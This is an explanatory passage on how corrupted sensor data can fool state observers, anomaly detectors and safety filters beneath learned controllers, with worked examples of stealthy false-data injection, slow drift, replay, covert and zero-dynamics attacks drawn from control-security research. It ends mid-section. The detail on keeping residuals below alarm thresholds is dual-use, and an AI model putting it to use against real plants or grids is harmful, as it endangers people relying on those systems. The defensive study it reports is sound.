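# Corrupted State Estimates Beneath a Learned Controller, and Why Its Safety Checks Can Miss Them

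## What does a controller know about the world, and what do its safety checks compare?

A control system steers a physical process by repeatedly taking measurements, computing an action and applying it. Car cruise control, autopilots, chemical plants and walking robots all work this way. To choose a good action, the system needs the *state* of the process, meaning the quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as position and velocity. Sensors usually measure some of these quantities with noise and leave out others. So a program called an *observer* combines the readings with a mathematical model of the process to compute a best guess, the *state estimate*. The *controller*, the rule that picks the action, uses this estimate.

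The safety checks usually rely on the same state estimate as the controller. This does no harm while the estimate stays near the truth. But if a fault or an attacker corrupts the measurements consistently, the controller and the checks both go wrong, and the controller can drive the system into danger while every check passes. The problem has become more pressing as engineers try to use *learned controllers*, which learn from data how to choose actions, because the case that such a controller is safe tends to rest on those checks.

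### One turn of the loop

The standard teaching example is a car heading straight for a wall. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use it throughout their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The state has two parts, position x₁ and velocity x₂. The wall is at x₁ = 0 and the car approaches from the negative side, so at x₁ = −2 it is two metres from the wall. The controller sets only the acceleration u, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The model consists only of position changing at the rate x₂ and velocity changing at the rate u. Under full braking, a car with speed x₂ needs x₂²/2 metres to stop, which is half a metre from 1 m/s and two metres from 2 m/s.

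The control loop runs ten times a second. A sensor, which in this example measures only position, sends a reading over a cable or network to the observer, which updates the state estimate. The learned controller uses the estimate to propose an acceleration. A *safety filter* uses the same estimate to decide whether to pass the proposal on or change it. The actuators, here the motor and brakes, apply the resulting acceleration to the vehicle. Meanwhile, an *anomaly detector* compares each reading with the value the observer predicted for it. Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, study this arrangement, in which one observer supplies both the detector and the filter.

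For a linear system, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, write the observer's update as

x̂(k+1) = F x̂(k) + G u(k) + L [ y(k) − C x̂(k) ]

where x̂(k) is the estimate for cycle k and y(k) the reading. The matrices F and G hold the model: where the state goes in one cycle by itself, and how the action pushes it. C picks out what the sensors measure. The bracket is the *residual*, the difference between the measurement and the predicted measurement (many papers call it the innovation). L is the *gain*, which sets how far a given residual shifts the estimate. In words, the new estimate is a prediction plus gain times residual.

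In this example update, the current estimate is x₁ = −2.00 and x₂ = 1.00, the vehicle is coasting (u = 0), and the gain is 0.5 for both position and velocity. The model predicts that a tenth of a second later the vehicle will be at −1.90, still moving at 1.00. The sensor reads −1.96 where the observer predicted −2.00, so the residual is 0.04. The observer adds half of that to each predicted value, so the new estimate is x₁ = −1.88, x₂ = 1.02. The velocity estimate changed even though no sensor measures velocity, because a vehicle that has got further than expected has probably been going faster than expected. The gain encodes that inference, so a false position reading also produces a false velocity estimate.

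The Kalman filter, the best-known observer, uses the gain L that minimizes the average squared estimation error, given how noisy the sensors and the model are. The noisier the sensors are relative to the model, the smaller L is and the more closely the estimate follows the model. If the noise is Gaussian, no other observer has a lower average squared error. This result accounts only for noise. The equation has no term for whether a reading is genuine, so the filter applies L to false readings just as it does to real ones.

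### When does a residual count as abnormal?

The simplest anomaly detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a fixed threshold. The *chi-squared test* refines this by scaling the residual to its normal spread. In the absence of faults and attacks the residuals r average zero, with a covariance Σ that engineers can compute from the model and the noise. The test forms

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

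and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. For a single sensor, z is just the squared residual divided by its variance. In normal operation with Gaussian noise z follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors, so a designer can start from a tolerable false-alarm rate and read off the α that produces it.

Suppose the residual in the vehicle example has a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The reading above was off by 0.04 m, which gives z = (0.04/0.02)² = 4. A detector tuned to raise a false alarm in 5% of cycles has a threshold of 3.84 and would flag this reading, but one tuned to 1% has a threshold of 6.63 and would not.

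Neither setting is practical. The average number of cycles between false alarms is one divided by the false-alarm rate, so at ten cycles a second the 1% detector produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Reducing that to one an hour means raising the threshold α to about 17.6, which corresponds to a residual of 8.4 cm. If a fault then suddenly adds 6 cm to the position reading, the 1% detector has about a two-in-three chance of flagging the jump in the first cycle, but the once-an-hour detector has only about a 12% chance. Its chance is highest in that first cycle, because afterwards the estimate shifts towards the false reading and the residual shrinks.

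Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift door, which does serious harm if it misses a person in its way, while a false alarm does little because people can nearly always take the stairs. They contrast it with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 fighter about to fly into the ground and has to put avoiding false alarms ahead of almost everything else. In a study during its development, one pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. Both examples concern imminent collisions, but the same tradeoff applies to alarms about residuals. A threshold high enough to keep false alarms tolerable can also let corruption go undetected, as long as the residuals it produces stay below that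 threshold.

Both tests so far use one residual at a time. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S(k) = max( 0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b )

The test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. Murguia and Ruths show that the constant b should be larger than the number of sensors. In normal operation z averages exactly that number, so with a smaller b the sum would climb to the threshold even with nothing wrong. If the vehicle uses b = 1.5 and τ = 9, and a fault holds the residual at 0.04, z stays at 4 and the sum goes 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10. The alarm comes in the fourth cycle, whereas the chi-squared test at its 1% setting would never raise one.

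Keeping a history therefore helps CUSUM detect small persistent deviations, which is its main attraction. But a deviation that keeps z below b still adds nothing to the sum, however long it lasts. CUSUM also takes more work to tune. A formula gives the chi-squared threshold, but no closed formula links CUSUM's threshold τ to the false-alarm rate, so Murguia and Ruths approximate the relationship numerically. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) covers an intermediate design that applies the chi-squared idea to a window of recent residuals.

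### What a safety filter adds

Unlike these detectors, a safety filter tests whether the next action is dangerous. It sits between the controller and the actuators and changes a proposed action if, at the estimated state, that action could lead somewhere unsafe. Auto GCAS is a safety filter for aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A safety filter works the same way whatever proposes the action, so Auto GCAS needed no model of the unconscious pilot, who was the controller in this case.

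It does need a definition of safety, and "has not hit the barrier yet" is too weak. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but is certain to. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the system can still stay out of trouble. For a vehicle moving towards the barrier, those are the states where

h = −2x₁ − x₂²

is zero or positive. This h is twice the distance that would be left over after a full-braking stop.

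The simplest filter computes where the proposed action would take the vehicle in one cycle. If that state is in the safe set, the filter allows the action; if not, it applies full braking. A smoother kind uses a *control barrier function*, a function like h that is positive inside the safe set and falls to zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast the function's value may fall, and the limit tightens as the value gets smaller, until at the edge the value may not fall at all. The filter therefore allows nearly every action when the vehicle is far from the barrier, but as the vehicle gets close, it gradually reduces the throttle it allows and then requires braking. Among the allowed actions, it picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

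Learned controllers are paired with filters because they lack safety guarantees of their own. They can outperform classical designs, but Arnström and Teixeira (2024) write in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* that they are "seldom used in safety-critical applications" for this reason. A neural network is usually too complex for anyone to prove much about how it will behave in every state, and penalising unsafe behaviour during training reduces it but does not guarantee safety in operation. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a design in which the controller pursues performance and a filter enforces safety, which lets the designer isolate the unverified parts. Because the safety proof covers only the filter, it gets no harder as the controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues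 add that a filter should raise confidence in a system but should not replace all confidence in its controller.

All of this depends on the filter getting the right state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the conditions for staying in a safe set as well studied "when the state is known". Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that real applications often violate this requirement because they have only noisy or estimated states. In a hardware test, Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, sent a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot through a field of obstacles. Its odometry, the running calculation of position from its own motion, drifted without any attack. With a standard control barrier function, the robot collided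 because the filter applied its rule to the wrong position.

### Three questions, two of them tested

It is easy to run together three questions that one might ask about any cycle of the loop:

1. Do the measurements fit the model?
2. Is the proposed action safe at the estimated state?
3. Is the estimate true?

The anomaly detector tests how well the measurements fit the state estimate, and the safety filter tests the action, but neither tests whether the estimate is true. In the basic arrangement, no component can do this because none has the true state to compare with. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) makes this explicit in its model, where the detector sits beside the controller and has access only to the measurements as received and the actions as computed. These may differ from what the sensor measured and what the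 actuator did.

The vehicle shows how a good fit and a safe-looking action can go with a false estimate. Let its position sensor slip by one millimetre per cycle, towards readings too far from the barrier. After forty seconds the reading is wrong by 0.4 m. With the observer from the worked update, the slip never moves the residual by more than about 2 mm, a tenth of its ordinary scatter, because the estimate moves along with the false readings. (The velocity estimate is off too, but only by 0.01 m/s.)

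Suppose the vehicle is at −0.55 m, moving at 1 m/s, but the estimate places it at −0.95 m. The controller proposes to coast for one more cycle, which lasts 0.1 s. The measurements fit the model, so a detector tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate is unlikely to react. The action is safe at the estimated state, because the vehicle would coast to −0.85 m and need 0.5 m to stop. But the vehicle actually coasts to −0.45 m and still needs 0.5 m to stop, so a collision becomes certain. Full braking instead of coasting would have stopped it with 5 cm to spare.

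The crude one-cycle filter keeps passing the coasting command until the estimate reaches −0.55. By then the true position is −0.15, and although the filter brakes as hard as it can, the vehicle hits the barrier at a little over 0.8 m/s. Every component worked as designed. Arnström and Teixeira use the term *deactivation* for this condition, in which the wrong estimate makes the filter accept some action that is unsafe at the true state.

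### Who or what corrupts the estimate

The slipping sensor could be a plain hardware fault. Sensors also fail by freezing, dropping out or picking up a constant offset. An attacker can get the same result by *spoofing*, which means sending a sensor a counterfeit of the signal it is built to detect, so that the sensor works properly but reports something false. An attacker can also alter a correct measurement on its way to the observer. Murguia and Ruths note that malware on the controller's own computer can have the same effect by changing the true measurements after they arrive but before they are used. Engineers call it *false-data injection* when someone replaces or alters measurements to make the estimate wrong.

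The model can also be wrong. If the brakes have worn and deliver less deceleration than u = −1, the observer predicts a deceleration that does not happen, and the filter uses a stopping distance shorter than the vehicle can achieve. With good sensors, the residuals may reveal the error, but possibly only once braking starts, which is late for this vehicle.

Designers know that inputs can be bad. Hobbs and colleagues describe failure monitors that watch for stale or missing signals, and "reasonableness checks" that reject values outside a plausible range. Auto GCAS has such checks so that a failed navigation unit cannot make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground. These monitors and checks catch gross failures, and so do residual tests. If the vehicle's position sensor freezes at −2.00 while the vehicle moves at 1 m/s, the prediction differs from the reading by 10 cm one cycle later.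 That gives z = 25, which is enough to trip even the once-an-hour detector.

The frozen sensor is easy to catch because its error does not depend on the detector. This independence is the main difference between random faults and chosen corruption. A random fault can look normal, as the slow slip did, but only by chance. Fault-detection research has mostly dealt with faults of a known form, such as constant offsets or random errors with a given distribution. Murguia and Ruths treat attacks as "induced faults", which lets them reuse the same detectors, but they warn against reusing the statistical assumptions. An attacker can pick any sequence of values over time, so a test built around an assumed distribution of attacks may miss others.

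What an attacker can do depends on its resources, which Teixeira and colleagues classify by what it knows about the system beforehand, which data it can read, and which data it can alter. Eavesdropping requires only the ability to read data and does not by itself disturb the system. Replaying recorded measurements requires reading and altering data but no knowledge of the model. A covert attack, which hides its physical effects from the measurements altogether, requires full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector.

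Published analyses often assume a strong attacker. Murguia and Ruths grant theirs perfect knowledge of the system, the observer and the detector, plus control of every sensor, which they call the worst case. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* assumes an attacker who can change the measurements at will, knows the observer's gain, the detector's threshold and the current estimate, and can evaluate the safety function at that estimate. A real intruder would have difficulty meeting all these conditions, so the follow-up by that paper's two authors drops the prior knowledge of the dynamics, the safe set and the gain. Its attacker still alters measurements, but otherwise only watches the observer's inputs and outputs and estimates the rest from recordings. Keeping the design secret is therefore weaker protection than the earlier assumptions might suggest, at least against someone who can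 read those inputs and outputs for long enough.

Teixeira and colleagues call an attack *stealthy* if the residual stays below the alarm threshold from the moment the attack begins. Whether an attack is stealthy therefore depends on the detector and its threshold. In the vehicle example, a constant residual of 0.04 m is stealthy for the chi-squared test at its 1% setting, but the CUSUM test flags it within half a second.

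## How can false measurements leave the error signal looking normal?

The error signal is the residual, the difference between each reading and its predicted value. The prediction comes from the state estimate, which is computed from the readings, so a false reading also shifts the prediction. If both shift by the same amount, the residual doesn't change. The clearest case is an estimator with no memory, which computes the state from only the current round of readings, because a few lines of algebra show when the residual stays the same.

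### One round of readings from a power grid

The control centre of a power grid works roughly like this. The state x is a list of n voltage angles, one for each *bus*, meaning a junction where lines, generators and consumers connect. A larger number m of meters report how much power flows along the lines and how much enters or leaves at the buses. In a common linear approximation, the DC power flow model,

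z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings (not the chi-squared statistic of the same name), e is the list of meter errors, and H is a matrix with m rows and n columns that follows from the grid's wiring and line impedances. No x fits all the readings exactly, so the control centre takes the weighted least-squares estimate

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

in which W gives accurate meters more weight. The residual is z − Hx̂, and the usual test raises an alarm when its length exceeds a threshold τ.

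Engineers had built a whole family of bad-data methods on this test. All of them assume that bad readings usually disagree with good ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this need not be so, a result they had first published in 2009. Suppose someone adds a list of numbers a to the readings, and a has the form Hc for some list c. The new estimate is

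x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc)

= x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c

= x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The false measurements shift the estimate by c, which can be anything, without changing the residual. Lowering τ would make no difference, because Hc is exactly how the readings would change if the grid's state really had changed by c. Nothing in this one round of readings distinguishes the false change from a real one.

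Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, so the estimate is the average of their readings. If they read 10.1 and 9.9, the estimate is 10 and the residuals are 0.1 and −0.1. Adding 2 to both readings raises the estimate to 12 but leaves the residuals unchanged. Adding 2 to only the first reading raises the estimate to 11 and changes the residuals to 1.1 and −1.1, which any sensible threshold would catch.

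So the uncompromised second meter protects the estimate, and the practical question is how many meters an intruder has to control. Liu and colleagues prove that controlling more than m − n meters is always enough to hide some error. That means both meters in the two-meter example, and 823 in the largest grid they simulated, a standard test case with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. An intruder who can choose which meters to control may need far fewer, because a change at one bus affects only the meters near it, which makes most entries of H zero. In the 300-bus grid, four well-chosen meters were enough to hide an error somewhere. Putting a specific error into one chosen state variable took 10 meters in most cases. Doing so without disturbing any other variable took fewer than 40, whichever variable was chosen.

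Hiding an error is much harder for an intruder who cannot choose which meters to compromise. When the intruder controlled a random 30% of the meters, a hidden error was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and only about 10% on a 118-bus grid.

The theorem holds exactly, but how far it applies to a real grid is less certain, for reasons Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The intruder must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and outages and which normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, so a change that is invisible in the model may be detectable in practice. People also usually take part in the decisions, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The simulations count meters but don't measure damage, which depends on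 what the control centre does with the wrong estimate.

### What memory changes

The observer in the vehicle example predicts each cycle's readings from its previous estimate. If all position readings suddenly jumped by two metres, they would agree with each other but not with the prediction. To keep the error signal looking normal, false readings therefore have to stay close to the prediction as well as agree with each other, which limits how fast they can move the estimate.

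A system with a single state variable shows how much of a limit this is. Let the state multiply itself by a factor a in each cycle (a plain number from here on) and respond to the action u with strength b. Leaving out noise, the system and its observer follow

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k)

x̂(k+1) = a x̂(k) + b u(k) + L r(k)

where L is the observer's gain and r the residual. Now let e(k) stand for the estimation error x(k) − x̂(k). Subtracting the second line from the first gives

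e(k+1) = a e(k) − L r(k).

The control action cancels out of the estimation error because the observer receives the same action as an input. In normal operation, the residual equals the error plus noise, so apart from noise the error follows e(k+1) = (a − L) e(k). With a = 1.2 and L = 0.4, the error shrinks by a fifth every cycle, even though the system would be unstable without control.

Someone who controls the sensor also controls the residual r, so the correction disappears. Each cycle then multiplies the error by the system's own factor a and shifts it by at most L times d, where d is the largest residual that raises no alarm. With L = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the largest shift is 0.04. If the error shifts by that amount in the same direction every cycle, it grows as follows.

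| Factor a | Error after 10 cycles | Error after 22 cycles | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.199 | approaches 0.2, never reaches it |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 | grows by 0.04 a cycle |
| 1.2 | 1.04 | 10.8 | grows by about a fifth every cycle |

For a = 1.2, the error passes 10 at cycle 22, a hundred times the largest residual that any detector with this threshold has received. Systems with a factor above 1 are *open-loop unstable*, which means that without control they move ever further from their operating point. Balancing robots and some aircraft are examples.

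A good controller does not fix this, even if it normally keeps the unstable system in place, because it acts on the estimate. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (Sui, Mo and colleagues, 2020) proves that as long as an attack changes the residual only by a bounded amount, the controller also keeps the attack's effect on the estimate bounded, so the true state grows without bound exactly when the estimation error does. Suppose the controller in the example halves the estimate's distance from its target in every cycle. The estimate then settles 0.08 from the target, which makes the system look nearly at rest, while the true state at cycle 22 is nearly 10.8 from the target.

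A tighter threshold helps little here. Halving d to 0.05 delays the error from passing 10 until cycle 26 instead of cycle 22, and cutting d to 0.01 delays it until cycle 35. For the stable system with a = 0.8, by contrast, halving d halves the worst error. Sui and colleagues point out that whether a linear system is vulnerable in this way does not depend on the size of the allowed residual, because an attacker can always scale the attack down and wait longer.

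### The room that noise leaves

Without noise, d could be zero. The error would then stay at zero, because the recursion can start only if the false readings change the residual. This differs from the grid, where the residual did not change at all. An attacker who can alter only sensors, and who faces an observer that was tracking correctly beforehand, must change the residual at least slightly to create an error, and noise makes that change hard to see.

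With noise, d limits the shift that the attack causes in the residual, and the noise adds its usual scatter to that shift. For a chi-squared detector, Jovanov and Pajic (2017) prove in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that the alarm probability stays within a given margin of its normal value if and only if the shift, measured relative to the residual's normal spread, stays below a corresponding limit.

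Suppose a detector for a single sensor is tuned to raise a false alarm in 1% of cycles. Shifting the error signal by half a standard deviation doubles the alarm rate to 2%, which a patient operator might notice. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation raises it only to 1.04%. At ten cycles a second, even someone who knew the normal rate exactly would have to count alarms for about eight hours before the increase stood out from chance by two standard deviations, and an unstable system would have failed long before then.

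Jovanov and Pajic extend the analysis to detectors that add up weighted squares of past residuals, over a fixed window or over the whole history. For these detectors they get upper and lower limits on the shift instead of an exact value, but their answer to whether the error can grow forever is the same.

### Which sensors have to be false?

With several sensors, false readings from some of them have to fit true readings from the others. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker who controls only some sensors can destabilise a system with a Kalman filter and still get past its failure detector. (Mo notes on the paper's web page that the published proof of one theorem is wrong, though the theorem itself is correct.) Sui and colleagues later proved a version that also covers attacks on actuators.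 For sensors alone, it requires a direction v in the space of states such that

- the system, left to itself, multiplies a deviation along v by a factor of size 1 or more in each cycle, so that v is what mathematicians call an unstable eigenvector;
- a deviation along v changes the readings of compromised sensors only;
- false readings from those sensors can push the estimation error in the direction of v.

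The vehicle heading for the barrier meets the first requirement, because an offset in position, with the speed unchanged, keeps its size forever, so its factor is exactly 1. Even if the vehicle also has an uncorrupted speedometer, somebody who controls only the position sensor can still push the position estimate off without limit, because a pure position offset does not affect the speedometer. During the push, the speed estimate is also a little wrong, but it differs from the speedometer reading by only about the speed of the drift, which was 0.01 m/s in the earlier example of the slipping sensor.

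An uncorrupted second position sensor would help far more with detection. Its reading changes one for one with a position offset, so the second requirement fails and its residual grows with the error. Detection therefore depends on whether an uncorrupted sensor responds to the drifting quantity, and simply counting the uncorrupted sensors can mislead.

The condition also depends on whether the observer uses its own earlier estimates. A *batch estimator* ignores them and computes the state from a short window of recent readings. Khazraei and Pajic found in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* that with such an estimator, the estimation error can become arbitrarily large even if the system is stable.

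The same algebra applies as in the power grid, but to a few successive readings instead of many simultaneous ones. In one of their examples, the first state variable keeps 0.3 of its value from one cycle to the next, a single sensor measures it, and the window holds two readings. Adding 2 to the first reading and 0.6 to the second shifts the estimate by 2, and the readings still fit the model perfectly. In general, an error of any size can go undetected in a single window whenever the uncorrupted sensors alone could not determine the state.

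Khazraei and Pajic also study a detector that compares each estimate with the one the model predicts from the previous estimate. This restores some memory to the detector and narrows the conditions under which such attacks are possible, but unstable systems remain vulnerable.

### How wrong can the estimate of a stable system get?

When Mo and Sinopoli's condition fails, the error is bounded, but the bound isn't guaranteed to be small enough to be useful. In *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli treat the attacker's best strategy as a control problem constrained by the alarm threshold, and use ellipsoids to enclose everything the attacker can reach.

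*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) bounds the largest estimation error at any single moment, which is the figure needed to set a safety margin. It assumes that the attacker controls every sensor and keeps each residual below the threshold. Its example is a stable system with two state variables, both measured, in which every disturbance and sensor error stays within ±0.5. The threshold is 1.72, just high enough that normal operation never triggers an alarm. The estimation error stays below 1.22 in normal operation, but under attack the bound rises to 19.37, nearly sixteen times as high.

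About 14.4 of that number comes from the false residuals. The other 5 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the observer no longer corrects because no genuine reading reaches it. The part from disturbances is alone four times the normal bound, so in this example even the tightest threshold would not bring the error bound under attack down to the normal one.

These are worst cases. The attacker does not control the disturbances, so an error of 19 would require unfavorable disturbances as well as a skillful attack. The bound is fairly tight, though. On 1,000 randomly generated stable systems, with an observer that Stafström and colleagues designed for the purpose, it exceeded the exact worst case by at most 44%, and by no more than 7% in nine out of ten systems.

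In the scalar recursion for a stable system, the false residuals add at most L d / (1 − a) to the error, so a designer can reduce this bound in proportion by lowering the gain or the threshold. A gain of zero would remove the attacker's influence, but also that of the sensors, so Stafström and colleagues search for intermediate gains. On 100 random systems, the error bound under attack was closer to the normal bound with their observers than with a Kalman filter, though the error in normal operation was usually larger. They also found that, in many cases, lowering the threshold to three quarters of the no-false-alarm level caused hardly any false alarms.

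They prove that no such bound exists for an unstable system, which agrees with the bottom row of the table above. As a remedy, they suggest a local controller that stabilises the system using direct measurements the attacker cannot reach. Such a controller changes the factor a, which a controller acting on the corrupted estimate cannot do.

### What each form of corruption needs

The worst cases above require someone to choose the residual freely in every cycle. Cruder forms of corruption need less knowledge or less access, and sometimes do nearly as much harm. The table sorts five of them by the three resources that Teixeira and colleagues use in their classification. Slow drift is not one of their scenarios, and its row follows from the scalar recursion.

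| Form | Knowledge beforehand | Data to read | What to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | limited knowledge of the model | none | some sensor or actuator signals |
| Slow drift | roughly how fast a drift can go unnoticed | none | one or more sensors |
| Replay of old readings | none for the false data | the readings to be replayed, recorded earlier | the same sensors, plus some way to disturb the process |
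| Zero-dynamics attack | an exact model of the process | none | actuators, possibly some sensors |
| Covert attack | the process, the controller and the detector | sensor and actuator signals | all sensor and actuator signals |

A *constant bias* adds the same amount to every reading. Each false reading still includes the true measurement, so the observer keeps correcting its estimate, but towards the wrong value. For a = 0.8 and L = 0.4, two thirds of the bias ends up in the estimate and one third remains in the residual. A bias of 0.3 that builds up gradually therefore produces a residual of 0.1 and an error of 0.2, which is the largest error any attack could cause with this threshold. If the same bias appeared all at once, the first residual would be 0.3 and would trigger the alarm. For a = 1, the entire bias ends up in the estimate and the residual returns to zero.

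With a *slow drift*, the amount added grows steadily. If a = 1, a drift of 0.04 per cycle makes the residual settle at exactly 0.1, which is again the worst case. This requires no knowledge of the state and no calculation, and, as the slipping sensor showed, it can happen without an attacker. A factor of 1 is common in practice because anything that adds up over time has it, such as the position of a vehicle or the level in a tank.

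For a = 1.2, neither form causes a runaway by itself. A constant bias leaves an error only twice its size. For the error to grow without bound, the corruption has to grow at the same rate as the error and cancel it out of the readings, which requires a precise model. If an attacker believes the factor is 1.19 and lets the corruption grow at that rate, the mismatch leaves a residual of about 2.6% of the corruption, and the detector raises an alarm once the corruption reaches about 4. An attacker who can read the observer's estimate has an easier task, because they can place each false reading at a fixed distance from the prediction. Stafström and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone who knows the model and can read the sensors can also reconstruct the estimate.

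In a *replay*, the attacker records readings during normal operation and later feeds them to the observer in place of the real ones. The controller and observer then respond to the recording instead of the process, so the real state gets no useful control. In the scalar system with a = 1.2 and the controller that halves the estimate's distance from its target each cycle, the difference between the current estimate and the one during the recording shrinks tenfold per cycle. After two or three cycles, the residuals look as normal as they did during the recording.

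Teixeira and colleagues combine the replay with a physical disturbance, because replaying recorded measurements hides harm but doesn't necessarily cause it. They warn that replaying data from only some sensors may not evade a residual detector. The other sensors still measure the real state, so to stay hidden the disturbance must not affect anything they measure, and the attacker needs some knowledge of the process to arrange that.

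The last two forms interfere with actions, and that removes a protection. If the actuator applies an extra action v(k) that the observer does not know about, the recursion becomes

e(k+1) = a e(k) + b v(k) − L r(k).

Now the error can move even if the residual never changes at all, and it can do so in a stable system. Sui and colleagues call an attack that leaves the residual entirely unchanged *strictly stealthy*, and they describe it as theoretically impossible to detect. They show that such an attack can drive a linear system without limit whenever two different sequences of interference would produce the same readings. (Real actuators have limits, which the theorem leaves out.)

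In a *covert attack*, the attacker alters the actions, uses the model to compute the effect on every sensor, and subtracts that effect from the readings, so the error signal looks normal. This takes a lot of effort, because missing even one sensor would reveal the attack.

A *zero-dynamics attack* needs no false readings if the process has a blind spot. For example, if two water tanks stand on one scale, the scale measures only their total weight, so pumping water from one tank to the other never changes the reading. Putting a separate scale under each tank would remove this blind spot. Real blind spots are less obvious, and finding them requires an exact model, but an attacker who has the model doesn't need to watch the process. Weerakkody, Liu and Sinopoli prove that in a distributed system with no noise and an unknown initial state, an attacker can stay stealthy only by using a zero-dynamics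 attack.

The table omits blocking the data because missing readings are obvious, although Teixeira and colleagues note that operators may attribute them to a bad network connection.

### Growing corruption that feedback hides

*On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) shows that a controller's commands need not grow even when the sensor error keeps growing. Detectors that compare those commands with their normal course may therefore miss a corrupted estimate.

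Suppose a vehicle on a frictionless track is set to hold its position, but its position reading drifts forward by one centimetre per second. The controller pushes the vehicle backwards until the reading stands still, which happens once the vehicle is moving backwards at one centimetre per second. Holding a constant speed takes no force, so the command returns to zero and stays there. After an hour the vehicle is 36 metres from where it should be. If the drift speeds up at a constant rate, the vehicle has to accelerate too. That takes a constant force, so the command shows a small deviation that never grows.

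The effect of a growing corruption depends on how many times the process adds up its input over time. Force adds up to speed and speed adds up to position, which makes two *integrators* in a row. For a loop with q integrators, Hassan and Sandberg prove that corruption growing like a power of time leaves only a bounded deviation in the command if the exponent is at most q. If the exponent is smaller than q, the deviation fades to zero. The theorem includes systems whose behaviour changes over time, such as a satellite on an elliptical orbit, but it assumes that the controller's response to a brief push is in one direction only. In simulations the result also seemed to hold for some loops that break this assumption, though they have not proved that.

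They define stealth by the controller's output alone, so false measurements that meet their definition would still have to pass any residual test on the same loop. The steady drift would pass such a test easily, because the slipping sensor in the earlier vehicle example drifted at the same speed and barely changed the residual.

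## Why does a safety filter approve an unsafe action when the estimate is wrong?

Once false measurements get past the anomaly detector, the harm they do depends on how the safety filter's rule responds to an error in the estimate. In a filter built on a control barrier function, the rule is a single inequality, simple enough to work out by hand for the vehicle approaching the barrier.

### The inequality

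In every cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Given a proposed action u_des, it picks, from the actions the actuators can deliver, the u that

minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x̂)ᵀ f(x̂, u) ≥ −γ h(x̂).

Here f(x̂, u) is the model's predicted rate of change of the state under u. The gradient ∇h contains the sensitivity of h to each part of the state, so the left-hand side is the predicted rate of change of h. The right-hand side limits how fast h may fall. With γ = 2, the value in Arnström and Teixeira's 2024 simulation, h may fall at up to 1 per second when it is 0.5, but only 0.2 per second when it is 0.1.

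For the vehicle, h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂². Position changes at the rate x₂ and velocity at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −2x₂ − 2x₂u. The inequality becomes

−2x₂(1 + u) ≥ 4x₁ + 2x₂²

and for a vehicle moving towards the barrier it rearranges to

u ≤ h/x₂ − 1.

Because acceleration is the only variable, the optimisation amounts to a cap on it. The filter passes any proposed acceleration up to the cap and lowers any higher one to the cap. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the cap is −1, which is full braking.

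### Where the proof needs the true state

If the inequality holds at the true state at every moment, h never falls faster than 2h per second, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−2t).

A margin that starts out positive stays positive forever.

But h(t) in this argument is the margin at the true state x, while the filter checks the inequality at the estimate x̂. Arnström and Teixeira are open about the assumption: an attacker cannot make the filtered system unsafe as long as the observer estimates the state correctly. Once x̂ and x differ, the filter computes its cap from the wrong margin. It also mispredicts how the estimate itself will move, because the observer adds its correction L r (gain times residual) to whatever the model predicts. The margin at the estimate actually changes at the rate

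dh(x̂)/dt = ∇h(x̂)ᵀ f(x̂, u) + ∇h(x̂)ᵀ L r.

The filter constrains only the part that contains u. Whoever controls the measurements controls r, and through it the rest.

### A position error of 0.2 m

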